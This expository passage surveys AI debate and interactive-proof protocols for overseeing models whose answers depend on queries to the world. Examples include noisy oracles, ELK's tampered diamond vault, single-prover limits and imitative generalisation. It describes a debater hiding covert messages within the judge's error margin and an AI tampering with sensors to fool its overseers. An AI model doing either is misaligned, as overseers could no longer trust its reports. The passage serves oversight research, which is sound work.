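The results of most experiments vary between runs. The 2023 paper models this with a *stochastic* oracle, where each query has a fixed probability of getting the reply 1. Each reply is independent of the others, including earlier replies to the same query.

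When a computation involves noise, a dishonest Alice can cheat by choosing the noise herself, a problem that Irving and colleagues raised in 2018 and left open. For example, if the computation includes 100 tosses of a fair coin, she can write "heads" every time. Each entry is plausible, so Bob has no false step to point to, even though the whole sequence has only about a 1 in $10^{30}$ chance of occurring.

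Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve it by having Alice state probabilities and letting neither debater control the random numbers. Each step of the program becomes a round of debate:

1. Alice states the probability $\hat p$ that the result of this step is 1, given the results so far.
2. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another. They add the two and drop any whole number from the sum. If either number is truly random, so is the result.
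3. If the result is at most $\hat p$, Alice writes 1 for this step. Otherwise she writes 0.
4. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks that $\hat p$ is wrong. The judge then repeats the step many times and compares the frequency of 1s with $\hat p$. Alice wins if they are close enough, and Bob wins if they are not.
5. If Bob never stops the debate, the result of the last step is the verdict.

In the caffeine review, Alice might say that three quarters of expert readers would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If Bob objects, the judge asks many expert readers and checks whether about three quarters of them find one.

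Alice cannot estimate every probability exactly, and small errors may add up. In a program with a million steps, errors of one in a million at each step could be enough to reverse the answer. The theorem therefore covers only programs whose output does not depend too strongly on small changes in the oracle. A program is *$K$-Lipschitz* at $\mathcal{O}$ if, for every input $x$ and every other oracle $\mathcal{O}'$,

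$$\bigl|\Pr[M^{\mathcal{O}}(x)=1]-\Pr[M^{\mathcal{O}'}(x)=1]\bigr|<K\,\sup_z\bigl|\Pr[\mathcal{O}(z)=1]-\Pr[\mathcal{O}'(z)=1]\bigr|.$$

The supremum on the right is the largest change in the probability of any single reply. If no reply's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the program's output changes by less than $K$ percentage points. A program that picks one sensor at random and reports its reading has a $K$ of about 1. In the worst case, $K$ is about as large as the number of steps.

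If the program gives the right answer more than two thirds of the time, the debate gives it at least 60% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of about 130 debates raises this to 99%.

*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the code that accompanies the paper, contains a correctness proof in Lean, so a computer has checked every step. The formal version differs from the paper in some details, including the constants, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to trust the formal version.

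### The price of a noisy check

When Bob objects, the judge draws

$$r=192\,d^2\ln 100,\qquad d=\lceil 150K\rceil$$

samples. With $K=1$, this is $192\times150^2\times\ln 100$, or about 20 million. The number is so high because the judge has to estimate a probability to within 1/1200, with at most a 2% chance of missing by more. The proof uses a fairly loose inequality for this, and a standard sharper one, Hoeffding's, would reduce the number to about 3.3 million. Either way, the cost grows with the square of $K$, so a program with $K=10$ needs a hundred times as many samples.

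Honest debaters may need even more samples, since they have to be accurate at every step. For a program of a million steps with $K=1$, each draws about 80 million samples for every step that queries the oracle, or up to 80 trillion in total. A debater might be able to estimate a probability without drawing samples if it is predicting human opinions, but usually not if it has to run a physical experiment.

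These figures rule out the noisy protocol for the million sensors. Suppose each sensor gives the wrong reading 1% of the time. A program could still find the parity reliably by reading each sensor 25 times and taking the majority, which makes 25 million readings. The program's $K$ is a little over 4, so a judge who had to settle one objection would draw about 370 million samples. The judge would need far fewer readings to run the whole program without a debate.

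Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that their theorem saves the judge work only if $K$ grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps. They are most interested in programs for which $K$ stays constant as the program gets longer. The judge's work then stays constant too, so debate eventually saves work. With the published constants, though, debate saves the judge queries only if the program makes more than 20 million of them.

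With $K=1$, even after 20 million samples, the judge rules against Alice only if her probability differs from the observed frequency by at least 1/600. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show how a debater could use this margin to convey information unrelated to the question. Alice could shift all her probabilities up slightly for one message and down slightly for another. The information she conveys grows with the square of the shift and in proportion to the number of rounds. For example, if a million steps have even odds and she shifts each by 1/1000, the proportion of 1s will be about 50.1% or 49.9%. Random variation in that proportion is only about 0.05 percentage points, so the verdict would still be correct, but a reader who knew what to look for could almost always tell which message she had sent.

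Holland and colleagues propose that Bob also check for small errors that persist across many rounds. This leaves less room for such messages but gives the judge more work.

### Events that happen only once

The noisy protocol requires experiments that the judge can repeat millions of times under the same conditions. A factory test or a survey question might qualify, but a one-time event such as last Tuesday's coin toss does not, because further tosses would show only how often the coin lands heads.

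If a one-off event left a lasting record, debaters can use the protocol for oracles without noise, because every query to the record returns the same result. For example, anyone can reopen the Webb telescope's images of the asteroid. But rereading the images does not reduce their error, because the noise in each one is fixed. Astronomers can average out some of the error only by taking more images.

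Records also help with things that change. The theorems assume that the oracle does not change between Alice's query and the judge's. If Alice reads a thermometer at noon and the judge checks it at three o'clock, she may lose even though she reported her reading correctly. The query therefore has to specify a time, such as "What did the thermometer show at noon?", and a person or device must have recorded the reading.

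### Who can query the world

The theorems also assume that Alice, Bob and the judge can all query the same oracle. If only some of them can, what debate can do changes greatly. The cases below show this for the parity of the million sensors, without noise.

| Who can read the sensors | What the judge needs to settle the parity |
|---|---|
| Everyone | One reading |
| Only the debaters, who cannot forge readings | A look at one reading that a debater reveals |
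| Only the debaters, who can forge readings | Nothing is enough |
| Only the judge | All million readings |
| Nobody | Nothing is enough |

A sensor reading that a debater reveals is as good as the judge's own if the judge can verify that it came from the sensor, for instance by checking the sensor's digital signature. The debaters narrow their dispute to one sensor, and whoever is right about it reveals the signed reading.

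Irving and colleagues tested a simple version with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and argued for different digits by revealing pixels, which they could choose but not change. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the revealed pixels. With six random pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. With six pixels from a debate in which both sides had to commit to an answer at the start, it identified 88.9%. In the remaining cases, the liar won by revealing genuine pixels that made the wrong digit look more likely. Selective evidence can therefore still mislead a judge who accepts only genuine evidence. The parity debate avoids this problem because its rules determine which reading the debaters must reveal.

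Sometimes the possibility of a check is enough to discourage lying. In an informal version of debate between people, the debaters described a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel. If Alice said that a pixel was green and Bob did not reveal it, he was in effect admitting that she was right. Irving and colleagues found that lying was extremely difficult once the players knew how to play.

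If the judge cannot verify a reading that a debater reports, a liar can report whatever an honest debater would have, and the proof about the hidden coin applies. Whether a debater can forge evidence often depends on details of the software. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), a system for checking factual claims, one debater searches a fixed collection of documents and the other searches the live web. If they disagree, a third model reads the claim, the debate and the retrieved evidence and decides. Debaters can invent results if they write their own summaries of what they found. If software copies the search results straight into the record, they cannot, though they can still choose what to search for.

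Links to sources are a partial remedy. The instructions to debaters in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) require the web address of any evidence they highlight, with a loss of points for misrepresenting it. A judge who can open the page can check a quotation with one query, but to a judge who cannot, an invented quotation with an invented address looks the same as a real one.

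**Only the judge can query.** If neither debater has read the sensors, Alice has to guess the parity and Bob cannot tell which half is wrong, so the debate saves the judge no readings. Debate is more useful when the debaters can predict a result without seeing it. Suppose Alice says an inventor's box will power a heater forever. Bob has never seen the box, but he can argue from the conservation of energy that it will run down within a month if nobody recharges it. The judge can test this with one experiment. If the box stops, Alice was wrong. If it is still running after a month, Bob's prediction has failed, but the judge still doesn't know whether the box will run forever.

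Training on human judgments works similarly, since the debaters only predict what people would say. Once training is over, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would also drop the judge's queries to real people and accept Alice's answer unless Bob objects. This is reasonable if the models have learned to predict people's judgments. It doesn't work for sensors whose readings keep changing, because the models can't know today's readings from their training. The debaters, at least, would have to keep querying the world.

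**Nobody can query.** The judge can still refuse to accept claims that nobody can check. Under the judge's instructions for mathematics debates in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), no one can run code, search or use a calculator. Alice may use standard undergraduate facts without proof. If she relies on an advanced result from elsewhere without proving it, the judge must mark her solution as incorrect, because the theorem she cites might not exist. This rule works in mathematics because Alice can supply the missing proof, whereas she could not prove what a sensor showed.

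### Sensors that someone has tampered with

A judge may query a sensor whose readings no longer reflect the world. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, examine this problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's locks and other machinery. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and it chooses a sequence that people would approve of after watching the predicted video. But some sequences might leave a fake diamond in place of the real one, or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there, and the video would look the same as if the real diamond were still in the vault.

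Suppose Alice says the diamond is safe and Bob says it is gone. If the judge can query only the camera, Alice wins whether or not she is telling the truth, because the camera shows a diamond either way. If the judge can also run other checks, Bob can win by suggesting one that reveals the tampering, such as weighing the diamond or looking for a picture taped over the lens. Debate can therefore be better than a camera alone, but only if the tampering left a trace that the judge can find and Bob knows where it is.

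Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install more sensors, perhaps with cameras that watch one another, but they do not want to rely on this because a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that deceives all the sensors at once. They also consider it dangerous to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

Another idea is to train the AI to report tampering. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching the video, and then tell the developers what really happened. The developers would reward the AI for giving the operator's answer instead of the viewers'. Christiano and colleagues object that this covers only tricks a person could think of. An AI might do well in training by searching thoroughly for those tricks, without learning to report others it knew about.

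Debate could help people think of more tricks, but Christiano and colleagues argue that it might still fail even if it worked as well as anyone could hope. They imagine an attack that corrupts the vault's computer memory through an effect in its transistors that no person understands. The AI that predicts the video may have learned about the effect from its training data. Teaching an AI to explain the effect in terms that people can check might take much more computation, so Bob might not be able to point it out. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that would work in every plausible case, so they reject a method if such a failure is possible, without estimating how likely it is.

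Tampering also violates the debate theorems' assumption that the debaters cannot influence the oracle. A dishonest Alice who can act on the world could switch sensor 412,007 from 0 to 1 before the judge reads it. Signed and dated readings would stop her from changing the record afterwards, but not from interfering with the sensor before the reading.

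## Why one prover is not enough when answers depend on the world

In the debate about a million sensors, the judge takes only one reading, but Bob has to know them all. A judge who did not need Bob would not have to rely on his skill or honesty. Chen and colleagues want to avoid debate because of this reliance. They doubt that it is realistic to assume, as debate does, two AI systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful.

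One prover is enough for pure calculation. Adi Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE (IP is short for "interactive proofs") shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true PSPACE claim, but has only a small chance of getting a false one accepted. The judge catches lies by asking questions that the prover cannot predict.

### Testing a formula at random points

The formula "$x$ or $y$" is true for three of the four settings of $x$ and $y$. Suppose Alice claims it is true for all four. The judge could check each setting, but the following method also works for formulas with 300 variables, which have far too many settings to check.

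The first step is to turn the formula into a polynomial, with 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". "$a$ and $b$" becomes $ab$, and "$a$ or $b$" becomes $1-(1-a)(1-b)$, so "$x$ or $y$" becomes

$$P(x,y)=x+y-xy.$$

This agrees with the formula at all four settings, but it also has a value when $x$ and $y$ are other numbers. All arithmetic from here on uses remainders after division by the prime 101, so the only numbers are 0 to 100.

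1. The judge asks Alice for $P(x,0)+P(x,1)$ as a formula in $x$. The true answer is $x+1$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. Alice needs a total of 4, so she sends $2x+1$.
2. The judge picks a random number for $x$, say 37. Alice's formula gives 75, where the true one gives 38. She now has to defend the claim that $P(37,0)+P(37,1)=75$.
3. The judge asks for $P(37,y)$ as a formula in $y$. The true answer is $37-36y$. Alice needs values at 0 and 1 that add up to 75, so she sends $37+y$.
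4. The judge picks a random number for $y$, say 82. Alice's formula gives 119, which leaves a remainder of 18.
5. The judge works out $P(37,82)$ from the original formula, gets 14, and rejects Alice's claim.

Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so in each round Alice's false formula has at most a 1 in 101 chance of agreeing with the true one at the number the judge picks. Her chance of escaping detection is at most about 2%. With 300 variables there are 300 rounds, and the judge still evaluates $P$ only once. The lines may become curves that meet more often, but a larger prime makes up for this. To cover all of PSPACE, the proof treats "for all" as a long "and" and "there exists" as a long "or", and adds a step that keeps the polynomials simple.

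### Why the test fails with an oracle

In step 5, the judge needs the value of $P$ at a point where $x$ and $y$ are neither true nor false, which anyone who has the formula can calculate. But suppose there are four sensors, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, and Alice claims that all of them show 1. If $\mathcal{O}(x,y)$ is the reading of sensor $xy$, the judge needs $\mathcal{O}(37,82)$, and no sensor has that number.

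It is possible to define a value there. Exactly one polynomial without squares or higher powers matches all four readings:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{O}}(x,y)=(1-x)(1-y)\,\mathcal{O}(0,0)+(1-x)y\,\mathcal{O}(0,1)+x(1-y)\,\mathcal{O}(1,0)+xy\,\mathcal{O}(1,1).$$

But the judge needs every reading to calculate it. The value at $(37,82)$ is 14 if the sensors show 0, 1, 1 and 1, but 10 if the last sensor shows 0 instead. With a million sensors, the judge would need essentially all the readings and so would save nothing. Alice could supply the value, but the judge would have no way to check it.

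Human judgment has the same limitation. A person can say whether an argument is convincing if its third premise is true or if it is false, but not if the premise has a truth value of 37.

### Almost every oracle defeats a single prover

A cleverer test would not solve the problem. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, proved that if a fair coin decided each of an oracle's answers, then with probability 1, a single prover could not convince a polynomial-time judge of everything in PSPACE.

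Their example is a parity question like the one about the sensors. Does the oracle answer 1 on an odd number of $n$-bit strings? A machine can settle this with little memory by going through all $2^n$ strings and tracking only whether the count so far is odd.

The proof changes a single sensor's reading. Suppose there are $2^{20}$ sensors, a little over a million, and the judge reads 1,000 of them. The number of 1s is odd, and Alice convinces the judge of this with probability above two thirds. At least one sensor has a probability below 1 in 1,000 of being read. If that sensor's reading had been different, the number of 1s would have been even, but Alice could have made the same argument. The judge would still have accepted the claim that the number was odd with a probability of almost two thirds. A sound method requires that probability to be less than one third, so the method fails however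 much Alice knows.

Chang and colleagues also show that a single prover may be unable to prove that something does not exist. Alice can prove that a database contains a certain kind of record by pointing to one, but if it contains none, she may have no short proof to show a judge. In a debate, her claim that there is none could stand because Bob would have pointed to such a record if one existed.

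A result in the same paper helps to measure what Bob contributes. The judge uses the halving method from debate, but tosses a coin at each step to choose which half to examine. This method works for every oracle and every PSPACE problem, but it catches a lie only if the coin picks the false half every time. With 20 halvings, that happens about once in a million attempts, and the judge would need about 727,000 attempts for an even chance of catching Alice. A Bob who knows which half is false at each step catches her on the first attempt.

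### Results that hold for every oracle

The theorem DEBATE = PSPACE doesn't have this problem, because its proof never turns the judge's program $H$ into a polynomial. Alice and Bob choose moves made of 0s and 1s, and the judge runs $H$ on them once. If $H$ includes a query to a person or a sensor, the judge makes that query. Unlike IP = PSPACE, DEBATE = PSPACE *relativises*, meaning that it still holds when every party can query the same oracle.

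In 2025, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute proposed that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety, a rule that Chen and colleagues quote. This is because developers can ask people questions but cannot write out human judgment as a formula. This rule of thumb has exceptions. If the judge is a program with known code, such as a proof checker, the polynomial method may apply. A result that relativises can also be of little use, for example if it ignores obfuscated arguments.

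The same pattern appears for larger classes of problems. NEXP contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. RE contains every problem for which some program eventually confirms each "yes" answer, though it may run forever when the answer is "no".

| Class | Enough without an oracle | Enough with any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
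| NEXP | Two provers who cannot communicate with each other, even if they would like to collude | Two competing provers who can question copies of each other |
| RE | Two such provers who share entangled quantum particles | Two competing provers who can point to places in a table of unlimited size |

The copies in the NEXP row are like the saved copies in Barnes and Christiano's debates. A copy that hasn't seen its earlier answers can't adjust later ones to fit, so a debater has to stick to one very long solution, of which the judge sees only a small part. The RE row is only of theoretical interest, since no real computer has unlimited memory.

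### Cryptography does not remove the limit

Chang and colleagues allow Alice unlimited computing power and consider questions that depend on exponentially many answers. Developers are more likely to need a check on a computation that an AI can carry out, and might accept a method that only an AI with impossibly large resources could cheat. For ordinary computations, cryptographers have such methods, called *succinct arguments*, which let a judge check a computation of $t$ steps in time that grows only like a power of $\log t$.

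With a random oracle, no such saving is possible in general. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that for some computations of $t$ steps, the number of queries the judge makes must grow in proportion to $t$. Longer conversations with the prover do not help, and neither does assuming that a cheating prover has limited computing power.

Alice needs no special ability to cheat. She can run the honest prover's program but reverse the oracle's answer to one query on which the result depends. She might, for example, treat sensor 412,007 as showing 1 when it shows 0. This takes no more queries than honesty would, and the judge can detect it only by reading that sensor. A judge who reads 1,000 of the million sensors has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of reading the right one.

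### Two conditions under which one prover is enough

Chen and colleagues avoid this result by restricting either the computation or the oracle. Their first condition is robustness. A computation is *$\varepsilon$-robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers are wrong. Their simplest protocol for such computations works as follows:

1. Alice carries out the computation and records every query and answer. She sends the judge a short code calculated from this record. She can later reveal any single entry and prove that it was there, but she can't feasibly change one.
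2. Alice uses an ordinary succinct argument to prove that the computation ends with "yes" if the answers are the ones in her record. This requires no queries, because the recorded answers are now just data.
3. The judge picks $2/\varepsilon$ entries at random. Alice reveals them, and the judge puts the same queries to the oracle.

If more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of Alice's answers are false, the judge has at most a 14% chance of missing all of them. If fewer are false, they cannot have changed the output. For $\varepsilon=1\%$, the judge makes 200 checks, whether the computation makes ten thousand queries or ten billion. Making 600 checks reduces the chance of missing every false answer to about 0.25%.

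The second condition is that the oracle must be a polynomial of low degree. Alice encodes all her queries in one polynomial and all the answers in another. The judge picks a random point, asks for the value of both polynomials there, and queries the oracle once to check that its answer to the first value equals the second. If even one of Alice's answers was wrong, this check fails at almost every point.

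| What the protocol requires | Cheating prover's computing power | Judge's queries |
|---|---|---|
| An $\varepsilon$-robust computation | Polynomial | $2/\varepsilon$ |
| An $\varepsilon$-robust computation | Unlimited | About $\sigma d/\varepsilon$, for an error of at most $2^{-\sigma}$ |
| A low-degree oracle | Polynomial | 1 |

In the second row, $d$ is the number of stages in a computation whose later queries depend on earlier answers. The formula leaves out logarithmic factors. In that protocol, the judge must also read messages whose length grows with $\varepsilon$ times the total number of queries.

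### Which questions about the world qualify

Questions with a wide margin are robust. If a candidate won an election by 55% to 45%, about 5% of the ballots would have to be altered to change the result, so 40 checks are enough. In the example where 400 of 600 studies support a drug, 100 would have to be wrong, so about a dozen checks are enough. A judge could do such simple sampling without Alice. She is more useful when the answers go into a long calculation, such as a statistical combination of hundreds of trials, provided that no small group of trials could reverse the result.

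Questions that depend on every answer are not robust. For the parity of a million sensors, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below one in a million, and the protocol would need more checks than there are sensors. The asteroid's path depended on only eight new positions, and one badly wrong position could have distorted the fit, so a judge might as well check all eight.

One example Chen and colleagues use to introduce the problem is a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. This is not robust either, because a single bad passage makes the answer "no". Their remedy, a majority vote among several people, doesn't reduce the judge's work here. Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages and 100 people read each one. Alice can get a bad passage accepted by falsifying about 50 of the 100,000 answers, or 0.05%. The judge then needs about 4,000 checks, compared with 1,000 if one person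 reads each passage.

Hardly any physical measurement meets the low-degree condition, since no instrument gives a reading for sensor $(37,82)$. Databases are more promising because, as Chen and colleagues point out, there is a standard way to extend any database to a low-degree polynomial. But calculating the extension at a new point generally requires every record, as the four sensors showed. The protocol is therefore practical only if the judge trusts whoever runs the database to do this calculation. It might suit a fixed archive or a patient registry, but not a question that requires a new experiment.

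### When the judge plays Bob's part

The judge in a debate makes just one query, so debate seems to escape the limit that Barbara and colleagues found. But *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows how to turn any debate into an argument with a single prover, as long as an honest Bob needs only polynomial time. The judge runs Bob's program as well as its own, sends Alice the objections Bob would have made, and then decides as before.

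Both guarantees carry over. An honest Alice wins against any opponent, so she also wins against this copy of Bob. A dishonest Alice loses to an honest Bob, and the copy is honest because the judge is running it. If the judge in the debate makes $q_J$ queries and Bob makes $q_B$, the new judge makes at most

$$q_J+q_B.$$

For the million sensors, the judge takes one reading and Bob takes up to a million. This is consistent with the result of Barbara and colleagues that, for some computations, a judge facing a single prover needs a number of queries proportional to $t$. The sum $q_J+q_B$ must therefore be at least that large, so if the judge makes one query, Bob has to make nearly all the others. Debate lets the judge leave most of the queries to Bob without reducing the number needed to check Alice, but the judge must rely on Bob to make them and to object when he finds a lie.

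How much this is worth depends on whether Bob's queries are cheaper than the judge's. Suppose a program needs a million human judgments at $1 each. A judge who did Bob's job by asking real people would pay $1 million. A Bob trained to predict the judgments for a ten-thousandth of a cent each would spend $1, and the judge would pay another $1 to settle the disputed one. If the program instead needs a million $1 experiments whose results nobody can predict, somebody has to pay the $1 million, with or without a debate.

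The result does not cover debates in which an honest Bob needs more than polynomial time, because the judge could not run his program. The original theorem of Irving and colleagues allows such a Bob, so debate can still decide every problem in PSPACE with an oracle, even when a single prover cannot.

### Oracles that sign their answers

Chiesa and colleagues also describe a way to do without Bob that works for every computation and does not require robustness. The oracle attaches a digital signature to each answer, which anyone can check but only the oracle can produce. Alice then gives a short cryptographic proof that she holds a full set of correctly signed answers and that they lead to her conclusion. In the example of the million sensors, Alice would still have to collect every reading, but the judge would not have to take any and would need the public key to check signatures.

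Chiesa and colleagues are mainly interested in privacy. A company may want to prove that a secret drug molecule passes a laboratory test, but a partner would need the molecule to repeat the test. They prove that with a random oracle, no general method lets a judge check such claims while keeping the secret safe, even if the judge may do as much work as the original computation. Debate does not help, because Bob and the judge could work out the secret by combining what they see. With signed answers, Alice can prove the claim without revealing anything else about the molecule.

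The judge now has to trust whoever signs, such as the laboratory that runs a test or the doctor who gives a medical opinion.

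## Knowledge that a model learned from data

A checked step or a signed reading gives the judge one fact at a time. A trained model may instead draw an answer from millions of observations, none of which settles the question alone. The answer then has no short derivation, and the judge has no single experiment to repeat.

In a comment on the debates between people, Barnes wrote that debate probably works poorly for supervising knowledge gained by finding patterns in data rather than by reasoning step by step. For example, Alice might say that a dog is a husky because it resembles the huskies in a million labelled photographs. Bob can point to a photograph she has misdescribed, but her conclusion hardly depends on any single photograph. Barnes thought that debate alone could answer such questions only if some branches of the argument were as large as the whole training set.

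### Learning the prior

Christiano proposed a remedy called "learning the prior", or imitative generalisation. A prior is what somebody believes before seeing the data. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes explains a simplified version with an example about dog breeds.

A developer has a set $D$ of labelled photographs and wants labels for a new set $D'$. The people available as labellers know what dogs are but not what the breeds are called. Every husky in $D$ happens to be standing on snow, while some of those in $D'$ are on grass. Two rules fit the labelled photographs equally well: a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or a husky is any picture with a lot of white in its lower half. A neural network may well learn the rule about white pixels and then fail on grass. A person would find that rule absurd, and the method is meant to make use of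 this reaction:

1. A search program proposes notes $z$ on how to label the photographs, such as a description of each breed.
2. People say how plausible they find various notes, without looking at the data. A model learns to predict what they would say.
3. People look at one photograph from $D$ at a time, take the notes as true, and say how likely each label is. A model learns to predict these answers too.
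4. The program searches for the notes with the highest total score. As it moves on to new notes, people judge some of those as well, so that the predictions stay accurate.
5. People use the winning notes to label a sample of photographs from $D'$. A final model learns to imitate them and labels the rest.

The score in step 4 adds the plausibility of the notes to their success on the labelled data:

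$$\log \Pr(z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log \Pr(y\mid x,z),$$

where both probabilities are the ones that people would give. Suppose that $D$ has 1,000 photographs and that people give the correct label a probability of 90% on each, whichever rule they follow. The sums are then equal. If people find the wolf-like description a million times more plausible than the rule about white pixels, it wins by $\ln(10^6)$, or about 13.8.

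Nobody has to study all of $D$, because each person looks at one photograph at a time. The final model labels only photographs of the kind it was trained on, because people with notes handled the change from snow to grass. If the search and the imitation worked perfectly, the labels would match those a person would give after learning everything in $D$.

In the two-worlds test, the labelled photographs would be the same whether "husky" meant a kind of dog or a kind of background, so no computation on $D$ alone can determine which meaning is right. People have to contribute a guess based on their prior. Their guess about dogs is excellent, but they have much weaker intuitions about how proteins fold. One critic objected that people are bad at judging the plausibility of even simple statements. Barnes replied that no better prior is available than the considered judgment of people with AI help,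 who could always adopt the network's own prior if they thought it better.

Data can also outweigh the prior. Snow is easy to recognise, so people who follow the rule about white pixels might give the correct label a probability of 99% on every photograph in $D$. That rule would then gain about 95 points over the other rule, far more than the 13.8 it loses for being implausible. Adding a labelled photograph of a husky on grass would do more to prevent this than any improvement to the search.

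Barnes describes the method as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. *Notes on Learning the Prior* identifies the form of the notes as the central issue. If they are plain text, the program cannot search them efficiently, and a text containing everything a vision model has learned would be extremely long. Debate could help, with Alice and Bob citing the few passages that matter for one photograph, but some knowledge may be impossible to put into words.

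Alternatively, the notes can be a neural network with captions on its parts, such as "neuron 327 responds to dogs' ears". Barnes compares this to helping a blind person label photographs. Written instructions would have to start from individual pixels, but the task would be manageable for someone who could read "floppy ears" and "fluffy coat" off the network. But the captions might be false. If the search captioned a snow detector as a husky detector, the labels for $D$ would be just as good. To catch the error, people would have to notice that the supposed husky detector takes no input from the detectors for ears, tail and coat.

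### Training may be cheaper than science

More directly, people could learn what the model has learned. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano and colleagues consider having AI assistants help people "do science", by which they mean all the ordinary ways of improving one's understanding, such as reading, making observations, proposing hypotheses and running experiments. They assume for the sake of argument that debate or a similar method has made the assistants honest. People whose understanding kept pace with that of the AI guarding the vault could then recognise tampering they would otherwise miss.

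Christiano and colleagues still find a counterexample. Training changes a network's parameters in whatever way improves its predictions, while science changes people's beliefs in ways they can follow, so there is no reason to expect both to reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. They compare a future version of AlphaFold with a system that could explain why each protein folds as it does, and think it very plausible that the second would take much more computation to train. In that case, the best way to understand biology might be to train large networks on biological data, and people would know little about these networks except that their predictions were good.

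This is a counterexample only because Christiano and colleagues require a method to use little more computation than it takes to train the AI without any supervision. The post *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate IDA* (2022) objects to this requirement. Its author had expected an argument that debate could be fooled, but found only an argument that it might need a lot of computation. The post argues that somebody with a valuable diamond should pay for as much debate as it takes to protect it. Its author concedes that the extra computation could matter greatly if AI companies are racing one another.

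Both sides can accept the cost argument, because they disagree about how much it would cost to close the gap in people's knowledge. A developer might pay five times as much for a system that people could supervise, but not a million times as much. Neither side estimates how many times more such a system would cost.

Imitative generalisation could avoid the extra work, because it searches for the notes that help people predict best without requiring anyone to discover them step by step. Christiano and colleagues raise a different problem. The notes that best help people predict the vault's video may not use familiar concepts. They might describe the positions of atoms, for instance, and never mention a diamond. People could then predict every frame of the video without being able to say whether the diamond was still there.

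Christiano and colleagues do not think this is hopeless. They imagine that aliens give us the program that simulates our universe, along with a way to watch it run. Discovering the program's rules unaided might take tens of thousands of years, but matching them to everyday objects might take only a few years, because the right match could be obvious once found. They still want a description of how people would recognise the right match, but they do not have one.

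### Checking a model by its predictions

A judge who cannot follow a model's reasons can still test its predictions. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) describes a seller who offers a buyer a model with 80% accuracy. The buyer could measure the accuracy to within three percentage points using about 700 labelled examples of their own. But this does not show whether 80% is good compared with what similar models could achieve. If the seller was careless, another model of the same kind might have reached 95%, and finding that out seems to require training one.

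Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, ask when an untrusted prover can spare the judge this work. They call the task PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct", a standard definition of successful learning. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) describes a version in which the judge wants to obtain a model almost as good as the best one in an agreed family using fewer labelled examples than the judge would need to learn such a model alone.

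Whether checking knowledge takes fewer examples than learning it depends on the family of hypotheses. Goldwasser and colleagues found one family for which checking takes far fewer examples than learning, and another for which it takes as many, up to a logarithmic factor.

They also give a protocol for functions that combine a small number of parities. Here the prover can choose which inputs to have labelled, which gives it a great advantage over the judge, who sees only random ones. To find out whether a hidden parity includes the seventh of 40 sensors, Alice can flip that sensor alone and see whether the label changes. Two random inputs would differ in just that sensor about once in a trillion pairs. The judge can still check her answer with random examples.

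A judge can also use a single prover, Alice, to measure a model's error. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) describes a method from Goldwasser and colleagues in which the judge hides examples whose labels it knows among many whose labels it doesn't know. To measure the error to within one percentage point, ignoring constant factors, the judge needs Alice to report the labels of 10,000 examples. It already knows 100 of these labels, but Alice cannot tell which ones. If she falsifies 1% of the labels, she has a 37% chance of missing all 100 hidden examples. With 300 hidden examples, that chance falls to 5%.

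These methods assume that the judge has some trustworthy labels, drawn from the same source as the cases that matter. That is reasonable for photographs of dogs, but Canetti and colleagues point out that it can be prohibitive when each label requires a physical experiment. To test a prediction about how two proteins interact, a laboratory may have to make both proteins, purify them and image them with an electron microscope. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) describes a setting in which the judge and prover have the same access to the data, and the judge makes far fewer queries than the prover but still more than one.

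### Two provers and one experiment

Canetti and colleagues consider a judge who has two models and wants the better one. Two competing provers, Alice and Bob, have more computing power than the judge. One of them is honest, but the judge does not know which. The judge needs only one query to choose the better model.

Suppose models A and B each predict whether two proteins bind, for every pairing of about a million proteins with about a million others. That makes $2^{40}$ pairs, or roughly a trillion. Model A is wrong about 1,000 pairs and model B about 2,500 different ones. Both are very accurate, but B makes two and a half times as many mistakes. The models disagree on only 3,500 pairs, so a judge who tested pairs at random would find a disagreement about once in 314 million experiments.

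Pairs on which the models agree cannot help the judge choose, since both are right or both are wrong. The protocol therefore samples only the disagreements:

1. Alice and Bob run both models on every pair and list the disagreements in a fixed order.
2. Each states how many there are. If Alice's total is false, Bob exposes it by halving, as in the debate about primes. After 40 halvings, they are down to one pair, and the judge runs both models on it. Alice can expose Bob in the same way.
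3. The judge picks a random number, say 1,204, and asks for the 1,204th disagreement. Whoever names a pair must also defend the claim that exactly 1,203 disagreements come before it, again by halving.
4. They repeat step 3 until the judge has enough pairs.
5. Alice and Bob report the experimental result for each pair. The first time they differ, the judge does that experiment and believes whichever of them was right from then on.
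6. The judge chooses the model that was right about more of the sampled pairs.

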